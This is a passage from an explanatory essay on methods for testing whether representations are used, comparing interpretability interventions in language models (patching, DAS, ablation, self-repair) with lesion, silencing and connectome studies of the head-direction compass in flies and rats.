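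In one of their two main tasks, the model had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it had to choose "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that". They ran about 1.4 million interventions in total.

In Liu and Chen's tests, the distance from an edited activation to the nearest natural one was a poor detector of false successes. They scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random false success as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. Distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the "he" or "she" task and never exceeded 0.62 on either task. The false successes were often closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change to the activation can change the decision through a planted pathway, while the model's own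 mechanism often needs a larger change.

For their own detector, they reran each intervention while forcing every MLP neuron after the edit to stay within its range in natural runs with the same answer. The score is the resulting drop in the model's preference for that answer, divided by its typical preference in natural runs. For example, if the typical preference is 4 and clamping the neurons reduces the preference after the intervention from 5 to 1, the score is 1.

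These are the AUROC ranges over both tasks and all four models:

| Detector | Pathway drives some neurons outside their natural range | Every neuron stays within its range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping later neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving later activity close to natural patterns, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

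The middle column makes the clamping methods look better than they are, because some of the planted units are silent in every natural run and clamping turns them off. The last column is a harder test because each neuron's activity is normal and only the combination is unusual. No detector was reliable in every model, so Liu and Chen consider this case unsolved.

They also found that DAS tends to find hidden pathways if they exist. On the "he" or "she" task, when DAS directions were trained in the presence of a pathway that drove neurons outside their range, 81–100% of their successes depended mainly on that pathway. In GPT-2, a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when the researchers prevented DAS from using the directions that carry the genuine signal, most of the remaining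 successes were false even with the penalty.

The original models, which had no planted pathways, showed little sign of the problem. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their natural range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B when DAS was barred from the most obvious directions. In that case, 49 of 154 successes on the "is" or "are" task looked suspicious, although nobody can confirm that they were false without a planted pathway.

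Liu and Chen tested how far this reassurance holds by applying the same threshold to the planted pathways. The threshold detected 80–94% of the false successes that involved out-of-range neurons, but at most 2.6% of those in which every neuron stayed in range. It also didn't cover pathways through attention. Ordinary interventions in these models therefore seem free of hidden pathways that involve out-of-range neurons, but they haven't been tested for other kinds.

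### When a part does more than the whole

In GPT-2's residual stream, the learned direction switched more answers than copying the entire vector did, although the vector contains that direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how a part can do more than the whole. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w describe how strongly the output responds to a change in each component of the activation. To a first approximation,

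effect of copying everything = w · Δ

effect of copying only the part along d = (w · d)(d · Δ).

If we divide the activation into perpendicular directions, their separate effects add up to the effect of copying everything. One direction can therefore exceed the total only if the others, taken together, push the output back. For a single pair of inputs, the largest possible effect is

½(w · Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖)

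and the direction that produces it lies halfway between w and Δ.

In the small network from the start of this section, w is (0, 2, 1) and Δ is (4, 0, 4). Copying all three units raises the output by 4, from 1 to 5. Copying only the component along the direction halfway between w and Δ raises it by 8.3. Any training objective that rewards a bigger effect would favor that direction over unit 3.

DAS is usually trained to maximise the probability of the source's answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested it on 90 tasks in 14 models. They first patched the last activation before the output, where copying the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input. The learned direction had a larger effect than this in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, and its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. When they trained DAS to match the effect of changing the input instead,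 the median difference between the two effects was only 3.0%.

The researchers also compared patching a learned direction with copying the whole activation earlier in the network, at 18,221 combinations of layer and position in six small models. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300, it changed the output although copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even when they copied another part of the sentence along with it. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the whole input. They came largely through attention, and 75% of the total effect at these places disappeared when the researchers held attention fixed. A learned direction can make a later token attend to a position that it would otherwise have ignored.

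These results also change how we should read published comparisons of methods. In the CausalGym benchmark, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as copying the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute this lead to the training objective, so it may not show that DAS isolated the relevant variable best. However, an inflated effect doesn't prove that the direction is wrong. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 also had a larger effect than copying the whole activation, but Makelov and colleagues had several reasons to consider it genuine.

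### Maps that can fit anything

DAS usually learns a rotation, but causal abstraction allows any reversible map from activations to the variables of a proposed algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it, so a match is no evidence of which algorithm the network uses.

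The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be counted, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Because each input leaves a distinct activation, a complicated enough map can recover the input and compute the algorithm's variables from it. After a swap, the map can return an activation that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires. The map then does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

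Sutter and colleagues tested this on sentences like the one about Mary and John, using models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible neural network as the map, they reached an IIA of 100% in models with random weights, which can't do the task. With maps limited to rotations and reflections, IIA came close to 100% only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and it rose roughly with the model's ability.

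One reply is that the theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee that researchers can learn this map from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Wu and colleagues made a similar point about DAS, which they think researchers should train on many examples and test on different ones. This helps, but the flexible maps also passed a test on held-out examples, so success on more sentences of the same kind is not enough.

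A second reply is to allow only linear maps. This excludes the extreme cases, but it assumes that the model encodes its variables linearly, which may be false. Even a single linear direction can inflate an effect, as Tanyel and Ayvaz found. Researchers who train probes have long faced the same trade-off between a decoder's accuracy and its complexity, and according to Sutter and colleagues they never resolved it. A reasonable precaution is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the model. If the score is just as high, it can't be evidence of anything the model learned.

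### Unnatural stimulation in the brain

Neuroscientists have a similar problem, because an electrode or a flash of light can make neurons fire together that normally never do. In *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code* (2017), Mehrdad Jazayeri and Arash Afraz treated the activity of a population of neurons as a point in a space, and distinguished perturbations that stay within the brain's natural patterns of activity from those that don't. This distinction affects what an experimenter can conclude about causes.

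A natural pattern of activity would be difficult to induce in the rat's head-direction cells. Neighbouring cells prefer unrelated directions, so a cluster of them excited by an electrode would signal several headings at once. If the rat then turned, it might be responding to a false heading or to a signal unlike any its brain had received before. In the fly, neighbouring cells on the ring represent neighbouring headings, so a small spot of light produces something close to an ordinary bump of activity. Kim and colleagues' artificial bumps settled at a natural size once the light was off.

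A ring attractor removes distortions of the bump, so an experimenter who waits a moment can be fairly confident that later stages are receiving an ordinary heading signal. In a transformer, the next layer reads the edited activation immediately. Later layers may partly correct the edit, but by then it may already have activated a hidden pathway. The researcher therefore has to start with a natural activation, which is easier in a model than in a brain because the researcher can record and copy every activation.

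Copying a natural activation can still create a combination of activations that doesn't normally occur. If a researcher inserts a whole activation for "Wednesday" into a question about Monday, other tokens may already contain information about Monday. Similarly, when a fly has a natural bump in the wrong place, other parts of its brain may still represent the correct direction.

### Checking a model experiment

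The simplest check is to copy the whole activation at the same layer and token. If this has no effect but intervening on a learned direction does, as with the MLP in GPT-2, the model probably doesn't normally use that direction there. If both have an effect, Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the ratio of the two effects and repeating the patch with attention held fixed. A null result from copying the whole activation isn't conclusive, because two real signals can cancel.

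Makelov and colleagues recommend intervening on the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers have computed for a token passes through it. They also recommend tests that don't depend on the model's final answer. They confirmed that the heads in layers 7 and 8 write to the direction they considered genuine, and that this direction closely matches the one to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive.

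After a successful patch, a researcher can clamp later neurons to their natural ranges, as Liu and Chen did, and check whether the model still gives the right answer. Deliberately adding a pathway to the same model first would show which kinds of false success this test can detect. The researcher should also try the patch in varied contexts, since it may have side effects that the original prompts don't reveal.

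Some of the experiments on weekdays and languages need these checks more than others. Engels and colleagues set the circular part of an activation to a calculated point and the rest to an average, a combination the model may never produce. Srivastav pushed activations along the language axis by five times the natural difference between languages. The output changed as predicted in both studies, but that doesn't rule out a hidden pathway. Wurgaft and colleagues moved activations along a curve fitted to natural ones, which carries less risk of this.

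Benchmarks can automate only some of this. *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares methods for finding the parts of a model that matter for a task. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, it mostly scores methods for locating variables by how often an intervention produces the answer that a proposed algorithm predicts. A high score shows that the researcher can control the answer from the located part of the model, but not that the model normally uses that part. Unit 3 and the false direction v in the small network would both score 100% by this measure.

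*MIB* also reports the result of copying the whole activation, and comparing against it can reveal a learned direction that does suspiciously well. But accuracy can't exceed 100%, and in Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments, 317 of the 1,103 inflated effects just before the output didn't show up in accuracy because both methods got every test question right. Researchers can verify the mechanism itself only in a model where they already know it, or at least know of one false route. Liu and Chen provide such a model by planting pathways, but this can't show how often such pathways arise in ordinary training.

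## Removing the representation: lesions, silencing and ablation

If an animal or a model uses a representation for a task, removing the representation should make performance on that task worse. Neuroscientists test this by destroying part of the brain (a lesion) or by silencing neurons. AI researchers use ablation, deleting a component's output or replacing it with an uninformative value. Removing a representation is easier than writing in a chosen heading, because the experimenter doesn't need to know how the neurons encode heading. But the results are harder to interpret, because many things can make performance worse.

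### The sun and the stripe

A fly can travel in a straight line by keeping the sun at a constant angle. In *Sun Navigation Requires Compass Neurons in Drosophila*, Giraldo, Leitch and colleagues (2018) tested whether flies need their compass to do this. They glued flies to a wire inside a ring of lights and showed them a single bright spot in place of the sun. Each fly moved the spot with its wingbeats, as in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

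Each fly held the spot at its own angle and tended to return to that angle on its next flight. After a two-hour break, the average difference between a fly's two headings was 63°, compared with 84° when the researchers paired flights at random. But the same flies generally kept a dark vertical stripe straight ahead.

The researchers also imaged the E-PG neurons in flying flies. The bump followed both a sun-like spot and a stripe, with the same offset for each, so an observer could have decoded the fly's heading equally well with either one. The offset was unrelated to the angle at which the fly preferred to hold the sun, so the observer could not have read the fly's goal from the bump's position.

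In three genetic lines of flies, Giraldo and colleagues silenced the E-PG neurons by adding a potassium channel that keeps a neuron's voltage low, so it rarely fires. The control flies carried the gene for the channel but had nothing to switch it on.

Most of the silenced flies flew toward the sun instead of holding it at arbitrary angles, so their headings varied much less than those of the controls. The researchers measured this variation with the circular variance, which is 0 if all the flies choose the same heading and 1 if their headings cancel out around the circle. They then drew 10,000 random samples of 50 control flies. The p-values in the table are the proportions of these samples that varied less than the silenced flies did.

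| Flies | Number in first sun flight | Number in second sun flight | Number shown the stripe | p, first sun flight | p, second sun flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 111 | 108 | 38 | – | – |
| Line SS00096 | 54 | 49 | 28 | Under 0.001 | Under 0.001 |
| Line SS00408 | 64 | 66 | 28 | Under 0.001 | Under 0.001 |
| Line SS00131 | 60 | 60 | 19 | 0.098 | 0.011 |

Giraldo and colleagues suspect that the effect was smaller in the last line because its neurons produced less of the channel. In a separate test, the headings of all four groups differed significantly in both sun flights (p < 0.0001) but not with the stripe (p = 0.10).

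The stripe result alone is weak evidence that the silenced flies were otherwise normal. Fewer flies took part, and the researchers had made the stripe taller because control flies followed a shorter one poorly. The sun flights are better evidence, since the silenced flies kept the sun in front of them and so could evidently see it and steer by it. But they could no longer hold it at any other angle. Giraldo and colleagues suggest that without a compass, a fly can't compare its current heading with a remembered one and falls back on a simple reflex of flying toward light.

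The fly therefore uses its compass to hold an arbitrary course, but doesn't need it to keep a stripe in front of it, even though the bump tracks the stripe just as well. So anyone who claims that a representation is used has to say for which task.

### Finding a smell in still air

Flies also seem to need the compass to follow smells. In *Odor tracking in flying Drosophila requires visual reafference and compass neurons*, Currea, Bignell and colleagues (2026) hung flies from a magnetic pivot that let them turn freely, and released vinegar vapour from a nozzle to one side. They measured the angle between each fly's heading and the nozzle, which would average 90° for a fly that ignored the smell.

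The researchers suspected that a fly finds its way back to an odour plume by tracking its own turns from the visual motion they produce. They first removed this motion by rotating the surrounding scene with the fly. In 44 flies, the average error rose by 16°.

They then silenced the E-PG neurons with the same potassium channel that Giraldo and colleagues had used. The flies started near the plume, and the researchers followed them for 40 seconds. In 23 silenced flies, the average error rose by 37° in front of a striped background and 39° in front of a natural scene. In 21 control flies it rose by about 15°, which was not statistically significant.

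In another experiment, the flies could start at any angle to the nozzle. Among flies that started more than 90° away from it, controls soon turned toward it, but silenced flies continued to face it no more often than expected by chance. Among flies that started within 90°, silenced flies did nearly as well as controls. The second result seems to conflict with the first silencing experiment, although these trials lasted only 25 seconds, so the flies had less time to drift away.

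Currea and colleagues also checked that the silenced flies could still see and steer. These flies followed a rotating scene as well as the controls did, and chased a moving bar at least as well.

Flying flies change course in quick jerks called saccades. Both silenced and control flies made fewer and gentler saccades when they faced the plume, so the silenced flies still responded to the smell. But only the controls' saccades tended to bring them back toward the plume. The E-PG neurons appear to affect the direction of the saccades, while the smell affects their timing and size independently of the compass.

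Odour tracking does not strictly require these neurons, despite the paper's title, since many flies with silenced neurons still faced the plume at the end of a trial. The experiment also doesn't show what the neurons contribute. Currea and colleagues propose that they store the fly's heading between saccades, but silencing would have the same effect if they only passed on a heading stored elsewhere. An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by shifting the bump between two saccades and predicting the direction of the next one.

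### Tracing the rat's signal to its source

Rats have head-direction cells in many brain regions. Researchers have lesioned one region and recorded from another to find out which regions depend on which.

| Region destroyed | Region recorded | Head-direction cells afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Anterodorsal thalamus | Postsubiculum | Absent |
| Postsubiculum | Anterodorsal thalamus | Present but altered |
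| Lateral mammillary nuclei, both sides | Anterodorsal thalamus | Absent |
| Lateral mammillary nucleus, one side | Anterodorsal thalamus | Present |
| Motion-sensing cells of the inner ear | Anterodorsal thalamus | Absent |

The review *Space and Memory (Far) Beyond the Hippocampus* calls the relationship between the thalamus and postsubiculum asymmetric, because the postsubiculum needs the thalamus for its head-direction signal but the thalamus can produce one without the postsubiculum.

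The mammillary results come from Blair, Cho and Sharp (1999), in *The anterior thalamic head-direction signal is abolished …*. They lesioned the lateral mammillary nuclei, a pair of small structures near the base of the brain, partway through a recording session and kept recording the same thalamic cell. This matters because a researcher who looks for head-direction cells only after a lesion might miss them by bad luck. The team also recorded more cells for up to three weeks, and after lesions on both sides the signal never returned.

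The same researchers had earlier found, in *Role of the lateral mammillary nucleus in the rat head direction circuit* (1998), that the mammillary signal leads the thalamic one by about 15 to 20 milliseconds. Yoder and Taube (2014), in *The vestibular contribution to the head direction signal and navigation*, conclude that the signal probably arises in a loop between the lateral mammillary nuclei and the dorsal tegmental nuclei, which receive information about how fast the head is turning. The signal then passes to the thalamus and on to the postsubiculum.

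The lesions alone would not have supported this conclusion. Destroying the inner ear's motion sensors also abolishes the thalamic signal, but these sensors detect the head's acceleration and can't store its direction. A ring attractor also loses its bump without its steady input. A lesion can therefore abolish a signal because the region supplied the value, updated it or just kept the circuit active. The case for the mammillary nuclei is stronger because they contain head-direction cells whose activity precedes that of the thalamic ones.

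### Rats without a head-direction signal

Lesions of the mammillary nuclei abolish the head direction signal in later regions. But Dillingham and Vann (2019) reviewed the behavioural tests in *Why Isn't the Head Direction System Necessary for Direction?* and found that the lesions often had only small or temporary effects on rats' ability to find their way.

| Task | Effect of mammillary lesions |
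|---|---|
| Alternate between the two arms of a T-shaped maze | None |
| The same, with a second maze so that smells and marks inside the first don't help | Mild impairment |
| The same two-maze task in the dark | None |
| Choose among eight arms spaced 45° apart | None |
| Find a hidden platform in a round pool, in a new place each session | Impaired at first, normal with practice |
| Find a hidden platform that stays in one place | None until the platform moved to the opposite side, then impaired |
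| Find a hidden platform from the shape of a rectangular pool | Strongly impaired at first, normal by the end |

The result in the dark is especially puzzling because, without visual landmarks, a rat should depend more on its internal sense of direction. Dillingham and Vann suggest that the lesions impaired performance in the lit version because directional and visual cues sometimes pointed to different arms, a conflict that darkness removed.

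The generally mild effects of the lesions have several possible explanations. Rats may solve a task another way, such as by learning a habit. Other brain regions may have head-direction signals that don't depend on the mammillary nuclei. Experience before surgery may also help. In tests where rats carried food back to a refuge, postsubiculum lesions impaired rats without earlier training, but another study found no impairment in rats trained before surgery.

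Lesions can also exaggerate the importance of head direction. In the regions that generate and relay the signal, only 12.5% to 60% of cells are head-direction cells. A lesion destroys the others too, and often damages neighbouring regions. In the fly, genetic methods can target the E-PG neurons much more selectively.

Gibson, Butler and Taube (2013) tested the habit explanation without surgery. When rats move about upside down, their head-direction cells lose their directional firing. The upside-down rats could still find an escape hole from either of two familiar starting places, but not from a new one. They seem to need the signal to work out an unfamiliar route but not to repeat a familiar one, so "navigation" is too broad a name for the task.

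Some of the strongest evidence in rats comes from a 2017 experiment that disturbed the signal instead of removing it. Researchers used light to inhibit the nucleus prepositus, part of the brainstem circuit that senses turning. In the dark, the rats' head-direction cells became unstable, although the rats moved normally. The rats also made errors in direction when they tried to return home, and the size and direction of these errors were in the range expected from the cells' instability.

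This agreement makes a general loss of ability a less likely explanation. A lesion that makes a rat worse at getting home might have affected its memory or motivation, but neither effect would let us predict how far off course the rat would go. However, inhibiting the brainstem might also have disturbed some other record of the rat's turns, which the rat could have been using to get home.

### Sudden loss and slow recovery

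The timing of the tests affects how to interpret the rat experiments, because rats tested weeks after a lesion have had time to compensate. Testing during sudden silencing leaves no time for this, but the rest of the brain may be working abnormally.

In 2015, Timothy Otchy and colleagues showed that suddenly silencing a brain region in zebra finches impaired their singing, but that singing recovered after the region was permanently destroyed. The silencing disrupted activity in HVC, a song-control region further along the pathway. After a permanent lesion, activity in HVC returned to normal within days, and so did the song. The finches had sung badly during silencing at least partly because HVC, which was undamaged, had stopped working properly. Similarly, rats that had learned a precise sequence of movements did badly when the researchers briefly silenced their motor cortex, but could recover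 the skill after losing it permanently.

The E-PG silencing in flies was long-lasting, so this kind of sudden shock probably doesn't explain the results. It also gave the flies' brains time to adapt, which would tend to hide the neurons' role, although abnormal development could have caused some of the deficits.

Another problem with brief silencing is that animals may notice it. *Optoception* reports that mice learned to use a change in their own brain activity as a cue, including when researchers used light to silence inhibitory neurons in the lateral hypothalamus. The mice performed at chance with a fake laser, so they had not simply been responding to visible light. A mouse whose behaviour changes during silencing may therefore be reacting to an unusual sensation. Silencing neurons elsewhere that the task shouldn't require is a better control for this than using animals without the light-sensitive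 protein, because those animals' neurons keep firing and they have nothing to sense.

### Backup systems and the microprocessor

Unchanged behaviour is also hard to interpret, because a backup can hide the role of the part that was removed or silenced. In Nuo Li and colleagues' experiments on the mouse cortex, either hemisphere could restore a planned movement after the other was briefly silenced. Blair and colleagues found a similar pattern in the rat's mammillary nuclei. After a lesion on one side, the thalamic cells came to resemble those of the intact mammillary nucleus more closely, which suggests that the intact nucleus had taken over.

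Removing two parts together can reveal this kind of backup. If removing A alone costs 4 percentage points of accuracy and removing B alone costs 6, removing both should cost 10 if they contribute independently. If removing both costs 60, each part was making up for the loss of the other. The extra cost is

effect of removing both − effect of removing A − effect of removing B = 60 − 4 − 6 = 50.

The calculation assumes that the score isn't already close to its limit. If removing A alone reduces accuracy to chance, removing B as well can't reduce it much further, whatever their relationship.

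Even perfect, complete removal can suggest the wrong function. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed this in 2017 with a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s microprocessor with 3,510 transistors. They removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still run each of three video games. Nearly half of the removals made no difference, and a similar number stopped all three games. Some stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong, which could wrongly suggest that those transistors are specific to that game.

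The chip's transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, and none is specific to one game. A single game can still depend on a transistor that the others don't need, because it happens to use an instruction that they don't, or because a particular error stops only that game. A neuroscientist might have mistakenly called the transistors that only Donkey Kong depends on the "Donkey Kong transistors".

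Jonas and Kording's measure was too coarse. They had complete control of the chip, so noise and poor aim were not the problem. If they had suspected that a transistor helped with addition, they could have predicted which sums would go wrong and checked those in every game. The analysis of the flies' saccades is more informative than an overall tracking score for the same reason.

### Three ways to ablate a component

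In a model, the researcher can remove exactly one component, but has to decide what to put in its place. The main choices are:

- Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros.
- Mean ablation replaces it with its average over many inputs.
- Resampling ablation replaces it with its value from another input chosen at random.

These can give quite different results. Suppose a model should answer "right" when x = +1 and "left" when x = −1, and does so according to the sign of

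output = x + (P − 5) + (|Q| − 3).

P is always 5, and Q is +3 or −3 at random, so neither contains any information about x. In normal operation, both terms in brackets are zero.

| Component removed | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Resampling ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | x − 5, always "left" | x, always correct | x, always correct |
| Q | x − 3, always "left" | x − 3, always "left" | x, always correct |

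Zero ablation makes P look essential because later processing is adapted to P's constant value. Mean ablation avoids this problem by leaving P at that value, but it fails for Q because it sets Q to its average of 0, a value Q never takes. Both failures are off-manifold effects, meaning that the model's output changes because the ablation introduces a value that doesn't occur in normal operation.

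Resampling uses only values that the component normally has, but it can introduce false information. Suppose instead that the output is A + B, where A = x and B = 0.5x. With mean ablation, A becomes 0, and B still gives the right answer every time. With resampling, A has the wrong sign half the time and outweighs B, so accuracy falls to 50%. Mean ablation tests whether the model can manage without A, while resampling tests whether misleading values of A can change the answer. Both tests are reasonable, but a reader who is told only that "ablating A" halved the accuracy can't tell which one the researcher ran.

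Hu and colleagues treat methodological choices as part of the evidence. They cite Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda, who found that the results of activation patching can depend on how the researcher corrupts the input and measures the output.

### Projecting out a direction

Usually a component contains more than one kind of information, and the researcher wants to remove only one. If the information lies along a direction v, a vector of length 1, the researcher can subtract the part of the activation a that lies along it:

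a′ = a − (a · v) v

For example, let a = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8). Then a · v = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and a′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The new activation has no component along v, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. This is zero ablation of a single direction. For mean ablation, the researcher adds back the average value of a · v, multiplied by v.

Removing one direction may not erase a representation. Each day on the weekday circle has a cosine and a sine coordinate. With Monday at 0°, removing the sine makes Tuesday identical to Sunday, Wednesday to Saturday and Thursday to Friday. Removing the cosine leaves seven different values, so later layers could in principle still identify every day. The researcher has to remove both dimensions to erase the day from the circle, and the model may still have a copy of it elsewhere.

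In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues set out to remove grammatical properties from the language model BERT. They trained a linear probe to find a property, projected out the directions it used, and repeated this until linear probes could no longer recover the property. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. This control matters because removing many directions can damage a model whatever they contain. Even after this procedure, a nonlinear probe or the model's own nonlinear layers might still recover the property.

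### Self-repair

When part of a language model is ablated, other parts can immediately compensate, much as backups do in the brain. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied the GPT-2 attention heads that copy a name to the end of a sentence. When they ablated these heads, others that normally contributed little began to copy the name instead. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation between whole layers and named it the Hydra effect.

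In 2024, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda studied this self-repair in several families of models by ablating single attention heads on ordinary text instead of a narrow set of artificial sentences. They compared a head's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the score of the correct next token, with how much the score fell after they ablated the head. For example, if a head adds 2.0 to the score but ablating it lowers the score by only 1.4, the rest of the model has made up for 0.6, or 30% of the direct effect.

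Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of many sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. Sometimes the model overcorrected, so the correct token scored higher without the head.

Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from a backup component. Before a model calculates its final scores, it rescales the activation to a standard size. Suppose the activation is (6, 8), with a length of 10, and the score for the correct token is the first number divided by the length, or 0.6. A head contributed (2, 0) to this activation, so its direct effect is 0.2. Without the head, the activation is (4, 8), which has a length of 8.94, and the score is 0.447. The score falls by only 0.153, because dividing by a smaller length enlarges everything that remains. Rescaling has therefore repaired about 24% of the loss. In the models Rushing and Nanda tested, it repaired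 up to 30% of the direct effect.

They also found a few neurons that normally reduce the score of the token the head promotes. Without the head, these neurons reduce it less. The repair therefore doesn't always mean the model has a second copy of the information or that it learned to cope with damage.

Later layers may partly undo many kinds of removal, not just the removal of attention heads. Ablating a component is equivalent to adding a vector that cancels its output, and *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reported that a vector added to an activation shrinks over later layers. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found in 2026 that language models resist small pushes along meaningful directions slightly more than other pushes. However, these studies used different interventions and did not measure how well the models compensated for ablated components.

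Unlike the finches' recovery, self-repair happens within a single run, without any change to the model's weights. To measure it, a researcher can rerun the prompt with the component still removed and the later components fixed at their values from before the removal. The difference between the two results shows how much the later components' changes affected the output. No comparable experiment is possible in a finch. A researcher could study something closer to recovery from a lesion by removing the component permanently and training the model further.

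### Designing a removal test for a model

Giraldo and colleagues compared a task that should need the compass with one that should not, and the same design would be useful for testing models. For the weekday circle, the task could be to answer questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", and the control could be to repeat the day named in the question. If removing the circle makes the model fail at the calculation but not at repeating the day, the model can still identify the day it read, just as the silenced flies could still see the sun. If it fails at both, the ablation may have erased the day altogether, and we would learn little about how the model calculates.

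Partial removal tests a more specific prediction. A researcher could shrink the circle around its centre to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of its normal size. If the model uses only the angle, as Engels and colleagues concluded for Mistral, its answers should hardly change until the circle has almost vanished, but they should deteriorate earlier if it also uses the distance from the centre. The three fly lines are a rough version of this test, since the line with the weakest effect may also have had the weakest silencing, but Giraldo and colleagues did not vary the silencing on purpose.

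Removing several components at once is much easier in models than in animals, but there are too many combinations to test them all. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, so researchers need some idea of which components might back one another up. Timing also matters, because once Mistral or Llama has copied the start day to the last token, removing it from the original token would probably have little effect, even though the model had used it there earlier.

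Removal is evidence that later stages use something from the removed part, but it can't distinguish this from the part helping to maintain the representation. For example, silencing the E-PG neurons removes both the memory of the fly's heading and the signal that they send to other neurons. Removal also doesn't show that the crucial information was heading, so experiments that move the bump are still needed.

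### "Necessary and sufficient"

Researchers in both fields often say that a component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it abolishes the behaviour, and sufficient if activating it produces the behaviour. The words have much stronger meanings in logic, where A is necessary for B if B never occurs without A, and sufficient for B if B always occurs when A does.

A removal experiment shows only that a system failed at a task in the conditions tested, with its other parts unchanged. Rats without their head-direction signal failed to find the escape hole from a new starting point but could reach it from a familiar one. In the odour experiment, the silenced flies did worse on average but didn't always fail. In such cases, it is more accurate to say that removing the representation impairs a specific, named task than to say that the representation is necessary.

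Activation experiments don't establish strict sufficiency either. Stimulating the fly's PFL3 neurons on one side usually, but not always, made it turn that way. The fly also needed working neurons between the PFL3 cells and its legs. PFL3 activity can therefore cause a turn if the rest of the system is in a suitable state. Similarly, when copying an activation changes a model's answer, all the later layers still contribute to that answer.

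Activating a part and removing it can also give opposite results. If a model outputs yes when either A or B is active, activating A alone produces a yes, but removing A when both are active changes nothing. If a second model outputs yes only when both are active, removing A prevents the yes, but activating A alone does nothing. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments would conclude that A matters in one model and not in the other, even though both use it.

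Engels and colleagues found that the weekday circle could convey the start day even when they replaced the rest of the activation with its average. To test whether the model also needs the circle, a researcher would have to replace the circle with its average and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

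## Evidence from wiring and from weights

Silencing the fly's compass neurons can't show whether they store its heading or only pass it on. Their wiring can help answer this, because neurons that sustain one another's activity need to be connected in loops. The wiring also shows which later neurons could receive the heading. A language model's weights are the equivalent of this wiring, and researchers can read every one exactly.

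### The compass under the electron microscope

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a brain, or part of one, and the synapses through which they signal to each other. Researchers make one by imaging very thin slices of brain tissue with an electron microscope and following each neuron from slice to slice. *The neuroanatomical ultrastructure and function of a biological ring attractor* (Turner-Evans, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) maps part of the fly's compass this way.

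Each E-PG neuron collects input in one wedge of the ring and sends output to the protocerebral bridge, a structure with a left and a right half. There it contacts P-EN neurons, which send their output back to the ring. Those from the left half of the bridge return slightly clockwise of the E-PG neurons that drive them, and those from the right half return slightly counterclockwise. Turner-Evans and colleagues inferred this offset from the neurons' shapes in 2017, and the later images confirmed that the cells form synapses with one another. In 1995, Skaggs and colleagues had proposed the same kind of offset for the rat.

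A ring attractor also needs inhibition, and the Δ7 (delta-7) neurons of the bridge have suitable wiring to provide it. Each receives input from E-PG neurons across much of the bridge and sends output to E-PG neurons in a narrow region elsewhere. Active E-PG neurons can therefore suppress those that represent distant headings. When the researchers imaged both populations at once, Δ7 activity peaked on the opposite side of the ring from the E-PG bump.

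Electron microscope images don't show whether a synapse excites or inhibits, so the team also measured which genes each cell type was using. E-PG and P-EN neurons make acetylcholine, which probably excites the cells they contact. Δ7 neurons make glutamate, which can excite or inhibit a fly neuron depending on its receptors. Earlier experiments had found that Δ7 neurons inhibit E-PG neurons.

In *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues (2021) found that these connection patterns are consistent all the way around the ring. The bridge's two ends could leave a gap in the loop, but another group of cells, the EPGt neurons, occupies the wedges in between and may close it.

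The match with theory is close, but Turner-Evans and colleagues also tested the circuit directly by silencing three types of neuron and watching the E-PG bump. One of these, P-EN2, is a second type of P-EN neuron and belongs to a loop that carries excitation from the E-PG neurons back to themselves.

| Neurons silenced | Role that the wiring suggested | Effect on the E-PG bump |
|---|---|---|
| E-PG | Drive the loops that sustain the bump | No clear bump, and the whole ring brightened when the fly turned |
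| Δ7 | Keep the activity to a single bump | Still one bump of normal width, but it moved erratically |
| P-EN2 | Help to sustain the bump | Almost no bump in darkness, but a clear one with a stripe in view |

The E-PG result is good evidence that these neurons help maintain the heading. The researchers blocked only the neurons' output, so a bump copied from elsewhere should have survived.

The surprising Δ7 result means that some other source of inhibition must keep the activity to one bump. This first map could easily have missed that source, because the team had identified only about 60% of the inputs in the bridge and the ring. Researchers had also expected another type of cell, the P-EG neurons, to excite the E-PG neurons directly, but the map showed no connection in that direction. The P-EG neurons contact the P-EN2 neurons instead.

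### Why a physical ring is convincing

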